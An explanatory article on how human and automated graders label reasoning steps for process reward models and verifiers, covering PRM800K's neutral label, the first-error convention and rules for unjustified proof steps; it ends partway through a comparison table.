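# Labeling ambiguous, partially correct and multi-inference reasoning steps

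## What is a reasoning step, and why are some steps hard to label?

Language models usually write out a solution to a hard problem before they give an answer. A reasoning step is one unit of that solution, usually a line or a paragraph, that receives its own label. Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step during training, not only on the final answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns from such feedback to score each step of a new solution. Outcome supervision takes less labeling effort because it needs only the final answer, which a program can check for many mathematics problems.

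A solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps, so checking only the answer can miss errors. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics look for errors in solutions by twelve open models of the time. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found mistakes in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, a collection at competition and olympiad level.

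### Who uses step labels

Most step labels are used to train reward models. In an early example from DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 model-written solutions to grade-school problems for *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a process reward model on these labels, then used it to pick the best of 96 sampled solutions and to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. Process supervision improved final answers little over outcome supervision, but correct reasoning required either step labels or a reward model that had learned to imitate them.

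At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the exercise on harder problems and at a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They put the PRM to work choosing among solutions: sample many attempts at a problem, score each attempt, keep the highest. The score of a solution is the probability that all of its steps are correct, which they computed by multiplying the probabilities of the single steps. With up to 1,860 attempts per problem, the chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time. (Multiplication also slightly penalizes solutions with more steps, so the way a text divides into steps affects its score before any person has judged it.)

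Step labels are also used to test checkers, which are models meant to find mistakes in reasoning. This use has grown as the frontier has moved to problems without a short checkable answer, especially proofs. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRMs have brought only limited gains over outcome rewards in reinforcement learning, and that attention has moved to general models that write out a critique. Testing these models also requires a set of solutions whose steps people have labeled. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, built such a set from physics problems to find out whether one model can oversee another's written reasoning.

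Besides human labeling, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) lists automated judging by a model and rollouts as sources of labels. A rollout label comes from sampling many continuations after a step and counting how often they reach the correct final answer. Pandit and colleagues point out that this measures whether a step can still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is right.

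### The habit of stopping at the first error

Most human step labels depend on where the annotator places the first error in a solution, meaning the earliest step that is wrong under the labeling rule in use. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first "major mistake", defined as a step that states something incorrect or that one would have to undo to reach the solution. They then treated all earlier steps as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. For most of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues ended the task at the first negative label.

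They stopped labeling at the first mistake partly to limit the work, since judging a solution without an easily checked answer amounts to finding its first mistake anyway. They also wanted a cleaner experiment, and labels beyond that point would have given process supervision a still larger advantage in information over outcome supervision. Zheng and colleagues add a reason of principle. If a step computes x = 2 where the right value is 3, and the next steps apply valid algebra to the 2, it is open to argument whether those next steps are "correct". A step that reasons validly from an earlier wrong result is called an error carried forward.

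The convention can be written as a single number. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the label of a solution with T steps is a position j between 1 and T + 1, where j = T + 1 means that there is no error. Pandit and colleagues depart from the convention by labeling every step and counting anything derived from a previous mistake as wrong.

When the label is a single number identifying the first error, it depends heavily on one decision. A grader who doubts step 4 cannot record the doubt and move on. They must either mark step 4 as the first error and stop, or accept it and keep checking.

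### Where a step ends

One annotated solution in the public PRM800K release shows how much the boundary between steps matters. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The answer is 40,000. A model wrote sixteen steps and arrived at 320,000, which can't be a factor of 200,000 because it is larger.

The first two steps restate the task and propose factoring both numbers. The labeler rated each of them 0, the neutral label, which here means that the step has no errors but makes no progress. The third step reads "I know that 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴", and the labeler rated it −1.

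The line 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴ contains two equalities. The first is false because 2⁵·10⁴ is 320,000, whereas 200,000 = 2·10⁵ = 2⁶·5⁵. The second is valid because 10⁴ = 2⁴·5⁴, so 2⁵·10⁴ equals 2⁹·5⁴. A grader with one label per equality would have marked the first wrong and the second right, but a single label for the line marks the valid equality wrong along with the false one.

The same labeler also rated some alternative third steps. One, which got a 0, reads only "I can use a factor tree to find the prime factors of 200,000." Another, which got a −1, has the same words followed by a colon and the false equation. The plan to use a factor tree is equally good in both. If the model had written the same mathematics but started a new line after the plan, the plan would have got a 0 and the first error would have appeared one step later.

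The labeler stopped at the third step, so the other thirteen have no human label. They include a complete and correct factorization of 20! and an error carried forward, where the model correctly picks the smaller exponent of each shared prime but takes the exponents for 200,000 from the false line.

In most cases, whoever formats the text decides where a step ends. Lightman and colleagues trained their generator to put each step on a new line. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPRM*, treated each sentence of a reference solution as a step, then added a setting between 0 and 1 to control how fine the division is. At 1 the model works through every subquestion, while at 0 it answers more or less in one go. Yeadon and colleagues instructed their models to number the steps and put one logical operation in each, and their annotators used that numbering unchanged. *GRPO is Secretly a Process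 Reward Model* (2025) describes splitting the text at points where the model was least certain what to write next, and treats the division as a property of the particular PRM.

These are ways of dividing text, whereas an inference is a single move from stated premises to one new claim. A line may contain no inference (like the restated task above), one, or several, and a line with several is a multi-inference step. Zheng and colleagues found that some raw model solutions were split into short, logically incomplete fragments, while others had long paragraphs that combined several logical components. They had a language model redo the paragraph breaks before any expert saw the solutions. This made the steps more uniform, but it doesn't guarantee that each contains exactly one inference.

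### Five kinds of step that resist a label

The factorization line is an easy case in one respect, since nobody disputes that it contains a falsehood. Others are harder, and they come in a few recurring kinds:

- Several inferences in one step. In a sample from *ProcessBench*, one step starts from the symmetry of cosine about 180° (true), derives cos θ = cos(180° − θ) (false), puts in 208° and simplifies to cos(−28°) (both valid, given the identity).
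- True but unjustified. A proof states that a sequence converges to 2, and it does, but nothing in the proof shows it. This is a justification gap.
- Partly correct. In a solution that Lightman and colleagues print, the model should subtract 12x from both sides of an equation and subtracts it only from the left.
- Valid but useless. Working modulo 23, where only remainders after division by 23 count, a model replaces t(t + 2) with t(t − 21), which is true and brings the answer no closer.
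- Exploratory. A model looking for a square root of 2 modulo 23 tries 3, finds that 3² = 9 will not do, and drops it for 5, which works.

These kinds of steps overlap, but they are worth distinguishing. The cosine step and the lopsided subtraction both mix right and wrong, but splitting makes only the cosine step easier to label. A split after its opening remark about symmetry lets that remark have its own label. The subtraction is a single operation left half done, so it has no natural place to split.

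Exploratory steps caused the most disagreement when Yeadon and colleagues discussed the results of their pilot, although they look harmless in the example, where the failed guess contains no false statement. The group settled on the rule that proposing an approach, testing it and abandoning it is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is an error, even if the solution later corrects it.

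Researchers differ on how to label a mistake that the solution later corrects. Suppose a model writes a wrong value, remarks two lines later that it should double-check, and corrects the value. Under the rule of Yeadon and colleagues, the line with the wrong value is the first error. *InT* (2026) uses a grading prompt to find the first "critical error", which excludes errors from which the solution recovers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) instead uses a prompt that defines a step as incorrect if later reasoning corrected a flaw in it.

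Each prompt's rule suits its purpose. The *InT* procedure has to find the point where a solution goes wrong and never recovers, so that it can write a replacement step that avoids the error. The noise-aware method fixes labels that are too generous when a model makes a mistake, catches it and still reaches the right answer. But a dataset built on one rule and a checker trained on the other will label the same line differently, even though each label is correct under its own rule.

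### Three sources of difficulty

For data labeling in general, *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes three problems: ambiguity, where the instructions do not contain enough information to determine the label; impossibility, where the item does not; and error, where the annotator did not follow the instructions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes of disagreement by whether they come from the data, the task or the annotators. A slightly different division is more useful for reasoning steps, partly because a mathematical claim is usually either true or false, even if the grader cannot tell which. A step can be hard to label because the grader cannot tell whether it is right, because the labeling rule does not settle the case, or because the step is too large for one label.

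Some steps are hard to label because the grader cannot tell whether they are correct. A physics solution from Yeadon and colleagues is a nearly pure example. The question asked how many values in a spectrum lie below 14, and the model claimed that every non-zero value occurs exactly twice. Numerical calculation shows that the supposed pair is really two distinct values, about 11.79 and 11.85. Both lie below 14, so the model's count was still correct. The rule is clear (a false claim is an error) and there is only one claim to judge, but a reader who cannot compute the spectrum has little chance of catching the error. Expertise, time or outside information can help. The experts who worked for Zheng and colleagues had doctoral-level training, but they hesitated over olympiad solutions until the researchers gave them reference solutions.

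None of that helps when every grader has already noticed the justification gap. Yeadon and colleagues do not count a plausible claim as false merely because its support is missing. Pandit and colleagues, who graded proofs, give no credit for a conclusion whose premise lacks sufficient justification. Two graders can agree on every fact about such a step and still label it differently if they work under different rules, or under one rule that leaves the decision to them. Adding graders would only measure their disagreement more precisely, so someone has to write a rule that specifies how to label these steps.

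The factor-tree line is too large a step for its label. Anyone with a calculator can see which equality fails, and the step is negative under a rule that any false statement makes a step negative. But that label doesn't record that the plan was fine and the second equality valid. Only dividing the line into smaller steps or using a more detailed label would keep that information.

In practice, ambiguity, partial correctness and multiple inferences overlap. A long step takes more work to check, so a grader is more likely to be unsure how to label it, and a rule for partly correct steps would hardly matter if every step contained only one inference. Because of this overlap, disagreement between graders is, by itself, weak evidence of why they disagree. In the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed about twice as often on whether a solution contained an error as on the exact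 step. Two annotators who name neighboring steps may disagree about the physics, about whether an unproved claim already counts as a mistake, or about which step to mark when one line proposes a bad idea and the next line uses it.

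## What did the neutral label in PRM800K mean?

PRM800K's neutral label was a middle option between right and wrong, and it went mainly to steps that are correct but don't advance the solution. OpenAI instructed its labelers to mark as negative nearly all unproved claims, half-right lines, and steps that combine a good inference with a bad one. Readers might easily expect those steps to be labeled neutral, because OpenAI gave three accounts of the label in 2023, and the one in the main text of the paper fits the labeling instructions worst.

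### Three accounts of one label

In the main text, Lightman and colleagues call a step positive if it is correct and reasonable, negative if it is incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it is ambiguous. Their examples of neutral steps are a step that is subtly misleading and a poor suggestion that is technically still valid. They allowed the label so that whoever used the trained model could decide later whether to count neutral steps as positive or negative.

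An appendix to the same paper defines the labels differently, without reference to ambiguity. A step is positive if it is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, contains only computations that are easy to verify, and makes progress toward the solution. A step is neutral if it meets all of these conditions except making progress. Every other step is negative.

The two definitions conflict even on ordinary lines. The annotated solution about 20! opens by restating the task. Under the main text, this step should be positive because it is correct and reasonable, but under the appendix it is neutral because it makes no progress. The labeler gave it 0, the neutral label. The definitions can also conflict on poor but technically valid suggestions. The main text uses such a suggestion as its example of a neutral step, but under the appendix it is negative unless it is also reasonable.

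Labelers worked from a longer set of instructions, which OpenAI published with the data, rather than from either of these. Phase 2 of the project produced about 95% of the labels, and its instructions use the words Great, Okay, Bad and Unsure. Great corresponds to +1, Okay to 0 and Bad to −1.

A Great step has to meet four conditions:

- Correct: nothing in it is false.
- Verifiable: a labeler can confirm it in about 30 seconds, with a calculator or a quick web search for a theorem if necessary.
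- Appropriate: it fits the steps before it. (Pointing out an earlier mistake that nobody had noticed also counts as fitting.)
- Insightful: it is something a smart person might reasonably try.

An Okay step is also correct, verifiable and appropriate, but it is redundant, stalls or adds nothing of value. OpenAI's examples include repeating a known fact, remarking that the problem is hard, and saying "Good job!" A Bad step is false, gibberish, hard to verify, unreasonable for the problem, or headed for an obvious dead end. So the instructions broadly agree with the appendix. The instructions are the best guide to what a 0 in the data means because the labelers read them.

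### Where the hard cases went

OpenAI illustrates stalling with a problem that asks for the last digit of 2^10000. A model starts listing powers: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. The last digits run 2, 4, 8, 6 and then repeat, and since 10,000 is a multiple of 4, the answer is 6. OpenAI told labelers to rate the early lines Great, because they help with understanding the problem, and to switch to Okay once further lines only delayed stating the pattern. The switch could reasonably come anywhere from 2^6 to 2^10.

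The correct line 2^7 = 128 can be Great or Okay depending on how patient the labeler is. Bad also covers repetitious patterns that should obviously stop, so a long enough list of such lines would presumably go from Great to Okay to Bad without containing an error.

Labelers could not use neutral as half credit for a partly correct step. A step that was mostly right but also stated something wrong counted as Bad. This rule explains the −1 on the factor-tree line, and it would also make the cosine step and the lopsided subtraction negative.

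The label for an unjustified step depends on how much work the reader has to do to check it. OpenAI told labelers to mark a step Bad if they felt they needed pencil and paper to check it, on the ground that the model had not explained it well enough. Labelers were also to mark a step Bad if it relied on an obscure theorem. A true claim is therefore Bad if it omits a long derivation, but it may still be Great if a competent reader can fill the gap in ten seconds. This standard is looser than the rule Pandit and colleagues used for proofs. It also varies from person to person, since OpenAI allowed extra time to labelers who were rusty in the relevant area.

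This rule turns a labeler's uncertainty into a negative label. The physics claim about paired values in a spectrum, for example, would be labeled Bad under OpenAI's instructions before anyone discovered that it was false, because few readers could confirm it in 30 seconds. The policy is defensible for training a verifier, since a model trained to mark down whatever a person can't check will miss fewer errors. But a −1 in PRM800K doesn't always mean that the labeler found the step to be wrong.

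A labeler could rate an exploratory attempt Great even if it went in the wrong direction, as long as the direction was not obviously wrong from the start. OpenAI wanted its model to learn to recover from failed attempts. The failed guess at a square root of 2 modulo 23 could therefore still be Great.

The table compares the three accounts. The entries for the main text and the appendix are literal readings of their short definitions, which do not mention most of the cases in the table.

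| Step | Main text | Appendix | Phase 2 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | Positive | Neutral | Okay |
| Keeps listing cases after the pattern is plain | Positive, or neutral if misleading | Neutral | Okay, eventually Bad |
| Mostly right, with one false statement | Negative | Negative | Bad |
| True, but takes pencil and paper to check | Positive | Negative | Bad |
| Poor suggestion, technically valid | Neutral | Neutral if reasonable, otherwise negative | Okay, or Bad if unreasonable |
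| Sensible attempt that later fails | Positive | Positive or neutral, depending on what counts as progress | Great |

Of the five kinds of difficult step described earlier, only the valid but useless kind regularly belongs under neutral. This limits which decisions Lightman and colleagues could leave for later. People using the data can still choose whether a step that makes no progress should count for or against a solution. Labelers gave partly correct and poorly explained steps a −1, as they did plain errors, so users can't treat those steps differently from errors based on the label alone.

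It is harder to find an example of the "subtly misleading" step mentioned in the main text, but one solution that Lightman and colleagues print comes close. After rewriting t(t + 2) as t(t − 21), the model writes that this looks simpler because it is now a difference of two multiples of t. The expression is such a difference, t² − 21t, but that is an odd reason to find it simpler, and the model factors it incorrectly in the next line. Lightman and colleagues call the justification strange and note that their reward model did not penalize it. Because they counted neutral as positive when computing scores, a high score can't show whether the reward model favored the positive or the neutral label for this step.

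### How much was left to the labeler

OpenAI did not try to draw a precise line between Great and Okay. In a problem about n!, for example, a step might just write out n! = 1·2·…·n. A labeler could call that Great, because recalling the definition is the natural way to begin, or Okay, because everyone knows it. The instructions include this example and leave the choice open. They also leave open whether a chatty compliment is Okay or Bad, which might depend on how the labeler feels about the tone. Labelers did not have to be "100% systematic about these gray areas".

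The solution about 20! shows the same discretion. The labeler gave five 0s, two −1s and no +1, counting the alternatives for the third step. One of the 0s went to the proposal to factor both numbers into primes and look for common factors, which is the whole plan of the solution. Under the instructions, a restatement is Okay if it adds no insight and sets no direction for what to do next. This line does set the direction, so another labeler could easily have called it Great. Two more 0s went to true remarks about which numbers divide a factorial.

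PRM800K also gave labelers other ways to record doubt. They could mark a statement "unsure" if it did not really meet the criteria for any of the three ratings. OpenAI asked them to use this option sparingly, and planned to review those statements and revise the instructions. The released data has a flag for steps that a labeler did not know how to rate, with a note that labelers rarely used it. Labelers could also report a broken problem, or give up on a solution if it was taking too long or the instructions were unclear.

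Lightman and colleagues removed two kinds of labels from their training set: those collected for quality control and those from cases where the labeler had been unable to complete the task. Together, these filters removed about a quarter of the 1,085,590 labels and 101,599 solutions originally collected. Some of the solutions that people found hardest to label are therefore missing from the training set rather than kept as neutral.

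### Why the collection method changed

Neutral steps caused a practical problem early in the project. In phase 1, the model proposed several alternatives for the next step, and a labeler rated each one. The solution then continued from a random positive alternative, or from a neutral one if none were positive. If every alternative was negative, the labeler could write a step by hand.

A neutral step barely advances the solution, so the next set of alternatives was often no better. Lightman and colleagues describe solutions stuck in "endless sequences" of neutral steps that were reasonable but made frustratingly slow progress. In other solutions, the model kept producing negative steps and needed constant human help. Many of the alternatives were also nearly identical, and labelers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. Phase 1 made up about 5% of the dataset, or some 40,000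 labels.

In phase 2, the model wrote each solution in full beforehand, and the labeler read it step by step until the first negative step. Labelers could no longer get stuck after a neutral step, since the next step was already written. They rated alternatives only at the point of the first mistake. They had the correct final answer but no reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to bias them toward one solution path. The 30-second test therefore mattered more, since a labeler who could not follow a step had nothing to compare it with.

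Phase 2 also changed which solutions labelers saw. In each of its ten rounds, Lightman and colleagues sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with their current PRM, and showed labelers mostly those that scored highest but had a wrong final answer. They did this to find errors the PRM missed, and they retrained it between rounds. The share of solutions that ended correctly fell from 85.1% in phase 1 to 13.2% in phase 2, while the share of correct steps rose from 58.6% to 74.1%.

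Lightman and colleagues do not report what share of labels were neutral. The share can't be worked out from their combined figure of 73.1% correct steps, because they divide steps only into correct and not correct and don't say how they counted neutral ones. Five of the seven labels in the solution about 20! are 0, but that is a single solution OpenAI picked to explain the file format, so it can't be used to estimate the overall share.

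### Does it matter how neutral steps count?

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to predict the probability that a step would be labeled positive (p₊), neutral (p₀) or negative (p₋). Treating neutral as positive gives the step a score of p₊ + p₀, and treating it as negative gives only p₊. To score a whole solution, they tried both taking the lowest step score and multiplying all the step scores.

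The difference can be large for a single step. Suppose the model assigns a restatement p₊ = 0.10, p₀ = 0.88 and p₋ = 0.02. The step's score is 0.98 if neutral counts as positive and 0.10 if it doesn't. Three such steps multiply a solution's score by about 0.94 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

Choosing among 1,860 attempts at each of 500 held-out problems, the PRM got these results (the number of problems follows from the percentage):

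| | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% (391 problems) | 77.6% (388 problems) |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% (387 problems) | 77.8% (389 problems) |

Lightman and colleagues call the differences minor and use the best combination, which counts neutral as positive and multiplies the step scores. The largest gap between methods is four problems. Counting neutral as positive gains four problems under multiplication but loses one under the minimum. All four methods ranked the same attempts, which removes some of the noise, but not enough to rule out chance. Even if the best and worst methods disagreed on only four problems and the best method won all four, a fair coin would produce a split that lopsided, in either direction, one time in eight.

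The neutral label may still make a difference that this test misses, because the test measures only whether the top-ranked solution has the right final answer. All the attempts at a problem came from one model. If most of them open with a similar restatement, a penalty for restating lowers their scores together and barely affects the ranking. This explanation is a guess, but it suggests that the distinction should matter more when a model has to judge single steps.

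Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a comparison of that kind in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*. They used PRM800K to train evaluators called ReasonEval, which give each step a validity score, p₊ + p₀, and a redundancy score, p₀. A solution takes the validity score of its least valid step and the redundancy score of its most redundant step.

To test error detection, Xia and colleagues collected 159 solutions that all reached the right answer. Undergraduates with a solid mathematical background found faulty steps in 83 of them. Xia and colleagues compared their validity score with a version that used p₊ alone, measuring each by AUC, the probability that an evaluator ranks a randomly chosen sound step above a randomly chosen faulty one. AUC is in percent here, and guessing scores 50.

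Counting neutral as valid was better for all seven models they trained. For the one built on Llama 2 7B, the AUC for single steps was 80.0 with neutral included and 67.1 without. For Llemma 34B, the largest, it was 92.8 against 89.6. The gaps were smaller, from 1.1 to 8.6 points, when the task was to judge whole solutions.

The likely reason is that a score based on p₊ alone makes a harmless restatement look like an error. Some of the test solutions came from Abel, a family of mathematics models that often begins by restating the problem. How the neutral label was treated changed OpenAI's score by at most four problems, but it changed Xia and colleagues' scores for finding faulty steps by 3 to 13 points. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two groups used different models and problems. The largest model also had the smallest gap, so a stronger evaluator might depend less on the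 choice.

Redundancy was much harder to detect than error. On 300 solutions from PRM800K's test set, half of them with redundant steps, the AUC for single steps ranged from 67.3 to 72.2. Evaluators built on models that were better at mathematics were also better at finding errors, but not noticeably better at finding redundancy. Xia and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the ambiguity of redundancy itself. They also suspect that the developers of the underlying models cared more about correctness than efficiency. OpenAI's instructions may be another cause. If a labeler may switch from Great to Okay anywhere between 2^6 and 2^10, even an evaluator that is good at mathematics can't predict exactly where the switch will come.

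Even so, the redundancy score had some practical value. Xia and colleagues took 10,000 model-written solutions and dropped those with a high redundancy score, which left 71.9% of them. A model trained on the remainder solved 21.8% of problems in MATH, the benchmark from which PRM800K's problems come. Random subsets of the same size gave 20.3% and the full set gave 22.2%. The model trained on the filtered set also wrote shorter solutions, averaging about 682 tokens against 723 for the full set. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

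Xia and colleagues define a valid step as one with no mistakes in calculation or logic. Their validity score, p₊ + p₀, equals 1 − p₋, but the negative steps in the training data include true ones that a labeler couldn't check quickly. A low score may therefore mean that a step is false or only that it skips too much.

### What later projects took neutral to mean

*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adopts the three labels for a benchmark of solutions to grade-school problems, but changes their meanings. Positive and neutral steps both leave the correct final answer attainable, and a negative step departs from the path to it. These definitions are closer to what a rollout label measures than to anything in OpenAI's instructions.

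The two readings differ on the physics claim about the spectrum, which was false but left the correct answer attainable. Under MR-GSM8K's definition the step need not be negative, while OpenAI would label it Bad. OpenAI would also label a true step Bad if confirming it took a page of algebra, even though the answer remains attainable. MR-GSM8K's definition also fits poorly with the rest of the benchmark, where annotators had to find the first error in solutions that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning. The neutral label does not affect the benchmark's scores, which depend on whether a model judges the solution correctly, finds the first wrong step and explains the error.

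The labeling prompt in *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stays much closer to the original wording, and much of it follows OpenAI's phase 2 instructions. The researchers wanted a PRM that would work in law, biology and other subjects as well as mathematics. They had Llama 3.1 70B label steps as GOOD, OK or BAD in solutions to multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. As in OpenAI's instructions, a step that takes extensive effort to verify is BAD, and redundant remarks are OK, with the same example of "Good job!"

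The middle category is then lost, because the prompt requires only the position of the earliest BAD step. Every step before it, whether GOOD or OK, is labeled 1, the BAD step is labeled −1, and the rest of the solution is discarded. The finished dataset has 440,217 steps labeled 1 and 47,163 labeled −1. The rule about verification still applies, so a −1 can mean that a step was too hard to check.

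Zeng, Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler prompt without the definitions. Agreement with their manual judgments fell from 83% to 7% on solutions marked correct with the full prompt, and from 70% to 62% on solutions flagged with it. The simpler prompt also left out the correct answer to the question, so the experiment can't show how much each omission contributed to the drops. The manual check covered only 30 questions.

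OpenAI had already dropped the neutral label in its own follow-up experiments. Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label steps for training smaller PRMs. They counted a step as incorrect if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% probability of being negative, and as correct otherwise, so the smaller models were trained without neutral labels.

There is no settled view of whether PRM800K measures progress. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) sorts datasets by whether their labels concern groundedness, validity, coherence or utility, and lists PRM800K under validity alone. That fits the common practice of merging 0 with +1, but progress is what separates those two labels. *PRMBench* (2025) tests validity and progress separately, with one category for detecting redundant steps and another for soundness, because redundancy does not make a step incorrect.

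Potato, a data annotation tool, has a template for step labels that follows the PRM800K numbers. In Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, 1 means that the step helped, −1 that it hurt, and 0 that it did neither. These labels describe a step's effect more than its correctness. A 0 means neutral only when the user turns on three-way labeling. By default, it marks a step that nobody has judged yet, so a 0 can mean different things in two Potato files.

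These differences matter most when researchers treat PRM800K's labels as correct and grade something else against them. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* checked its automatic labels against PRM800K's human ones. With one 7B model, its noise correction raised accuracy from 0.610 to 0.710 and F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.521 to 0.685. The method started from rollout labels, which may well approve a true step that skips a long derivation, since the model can continue from it to the right answer. A labeler who needed pencil and paper to check that step would have marked it Bad. The comparison would then count the approval as an error by the automatic method, even though the step is true.

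## Is a correct but unjustified step an error?

Whether a correct but unjustified step counts as an error depends on the labeling rule. Graders who follow competition practice withhold credit for a true claim that a proof needs but doesn't establish, while graders who look only for false statements accept it. Several newer projects instead sort gaps in justification by severity, which requires deciding how much work a solution may leave to the reader.

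### A step to grade

Suppose a problem defines a sequence by a₁ = 1 and aₙ₊₁ = √(2 + aₙ), and asks for a proof that it converges to 2. The terms begin 1, 1.732, 1.932, 1.983. A model answers in two steps:

- Step 1. The sequence is increasing and bounded above by 2, so it converges to some limit L.
- Step 2. L must satisfy L = √(2 + L), so L² − L − 2 = 0 and L is 2 or −1. Every term is positive, so L = 2.

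Everything here is true. Step 1 relies on the standard theorem that an increasing sequence with an upper bound converges, and few graders would want a proof of that theorem. But the solution contains no justification for the claims that this particular sequence increases and stays below 2.

The missing argument takes two lines. If aₙ is less than 2, then 2 + aₙ is less than 4, so its square root, the next term, is also less than 2. And aₙ₊₁² − aₙ² = 2 + aₙ − aₙ² = (2 − aₙ)(1 + aₙ), which is positive when aₙ is between 0 and 2, so each term is larger than the one before. A lecturer could do this in her head, but it is most of the work in the problem, since the only step left is to solve a quadratic equation.

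### Rules that give a yes or a no

Step 1 is incorrect under the Hard2Verify rule. Pandit and colleagues give no credit for a conclusion whose premise is unjustified or misapplied, and the conclusion that the sequence converges rests on the unproved claim that it increases and stays below 2. Step 2 would presumably be marked incorrect too, because they also mark down anything derived from a mistake. This is harsh, since Step 2's algebra is correct and its starting point is true.

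They took this strictness from competitions, where a solution must be correct throughout to earn full points. The experts who judged AI systems on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) likewise checked whether each step was correct and sufficiently justified.

ProcessBench lists "completeness errors" alongside mathematical, logical and conceptual ones, and defines them as missing conditions, constraints or necessary justifications that affect the validity of the solution. Whether step 1 contains such an error depends on what "validity" means. The gap is an error if the text has to prove the conclusion, but not if the conclusion only has to be true, because the sequence does converge. Zheng and colleagues encouraged annotators to rely on their own expertise and didn't require them to record the type of error, so a label in the dataset doesn't show whether the annotator objected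 to a falsehood or to a gap.

The ambiguity may matter less in ProcessBench than it would in Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues count 10.3% of ProcessBench problems as open-ended, compared with 78.5% of those in Hard2Verify. When a problem only requires a number, a solver can reasonably leave out more of the argument.

Yeadon and colleagues, in their physics study *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, would leave step 1 unmarked, since they don't count a plausible claim as false just because it lacks support. The label then depends on something a calculation can often settle. The rule is weak when the task is to prove something. Under a literal reading, a "proof" consisting only of the sentence "The sequence converges to 2" would contain no error.

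### Rules that sort gaps by severity

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a language model write a solution to an olympiad problem, prompted a verifier to list the solution's faults, and sent the list back for revision. They report that this procedure solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with each of three models.

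Their verifier has to classify each fault as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the chain of the proof through a false calculation or an invalid inference, such as concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. The verifier then skips everything that relies on the error but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases in a proof by cases. At a justification gap, the verifier explains what is missing, assumes the step's conclusion is true, and continues checking.

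Under this scheme, step 1 is a justification gap, and the verifier still checks step 2. If the model had also solved the quadratic incorrectly, Huang and Yang's verifier would report both faults, while a grader who marks step 1 as the first error and stops would miss the mistake in the quadratic.

The scheme can still reject a proof for missing justification. Under the verifier's instructions, a solution is correct only if every step is rigorously justified. But Huang and Yang divide gaps into major and minor, and they reject a solution only if critical errors or major gaps persist through repeated revision. They concede that minor gaps "may not even be well defined", because a reader could see one as a concise argument.

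A finer classification comes from Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. They have a model rewrite a proof as a set of small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check each module separately. When the checker rejects a module, it has to choose one of these classes:

- Genuine gap: the justification is missing, an expert wouldn't find the claim obvious, and closing the gap would take a substantive new argument.
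- Acceptable elision: the justification is missing, but the claim is correct, and it is either obvious to an expert or doesn't need an explicit argument.
- Local repair: the stated justification is wrong, but the claim is correct or needs only a small fix, such as changing a sign or citing the right lemma.

All three come with the verdict "INCORRECT", even the elision that the checker labeled acceptable. A second model, the calibrator, then uses the reports to select which steps of the original proof to mark wrong. Barkallah and colleagues tell it to be "strict but not pedantic". An unjustified claim that the argument depends on makes a step incorrect, but omitted routine algebra does not. Users can describe a different threshold in ordinary language, for instance to catch small ambiguities before publishing a paper.

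Step 1 is an acceptable elision for an expert, but it fits none of the classes for a reader who doesn't find it obvious. Two lines would close it, so it isn't a genuine gap, and it has no wrong justification to replace, so it isn't a local repair. Many textbook exercises consist of claims like this, which aren't obvious but are easy to prove.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, use one model to propose possible errors and another to judge each proposal. The proposer should flag a gap only if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods. Their examples of such gaps include a missing base case in an induction, a theorem applied without checking its conditions, and a claim made "by symmetry" without showing that the symmetry holds.

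The judging model then labels each proposed error NOT_REAL, MINOR or SUBSTANTIAL, and only a substantial error counts against the solution. Nie and colleagues warn it that an absent derivation shows at most a gap, and doesn't show that the conclusion is false. How serious a gap is depends on a written policy, which they vary by benchmark:

- Putnam100 contains official solutions to problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition, along with flawed solutions by models. A gap may be minor if the intended argument is right, the omitted detail isn't something the problem explicitly asks for, and a competent reader can readily supply it without changing the method.
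- For Hard2Verify they adopt the standard of a rigorous olympiad solution. A missing nontrivial argument is substantial even if the final answer is correct, while missing routine details are minor.
- FirstProof-Eval contains research problems, and here they accept proof sketches. A gap is minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, with no verified reason that the route fails. This holds even if the omitted lemma is nontrivial and hard to fill in.

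The most advanced mathematics therefore gets the most lenient policy. Nie and colleagues explain that what counts as an error differs between tasks, and that a flaw acceptable in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in production.

### One step under every rule

The table applies each rule to step 1. These are readings of the written rules, since none of these groups graded this particular step.

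| Rule | Label for step 1 | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
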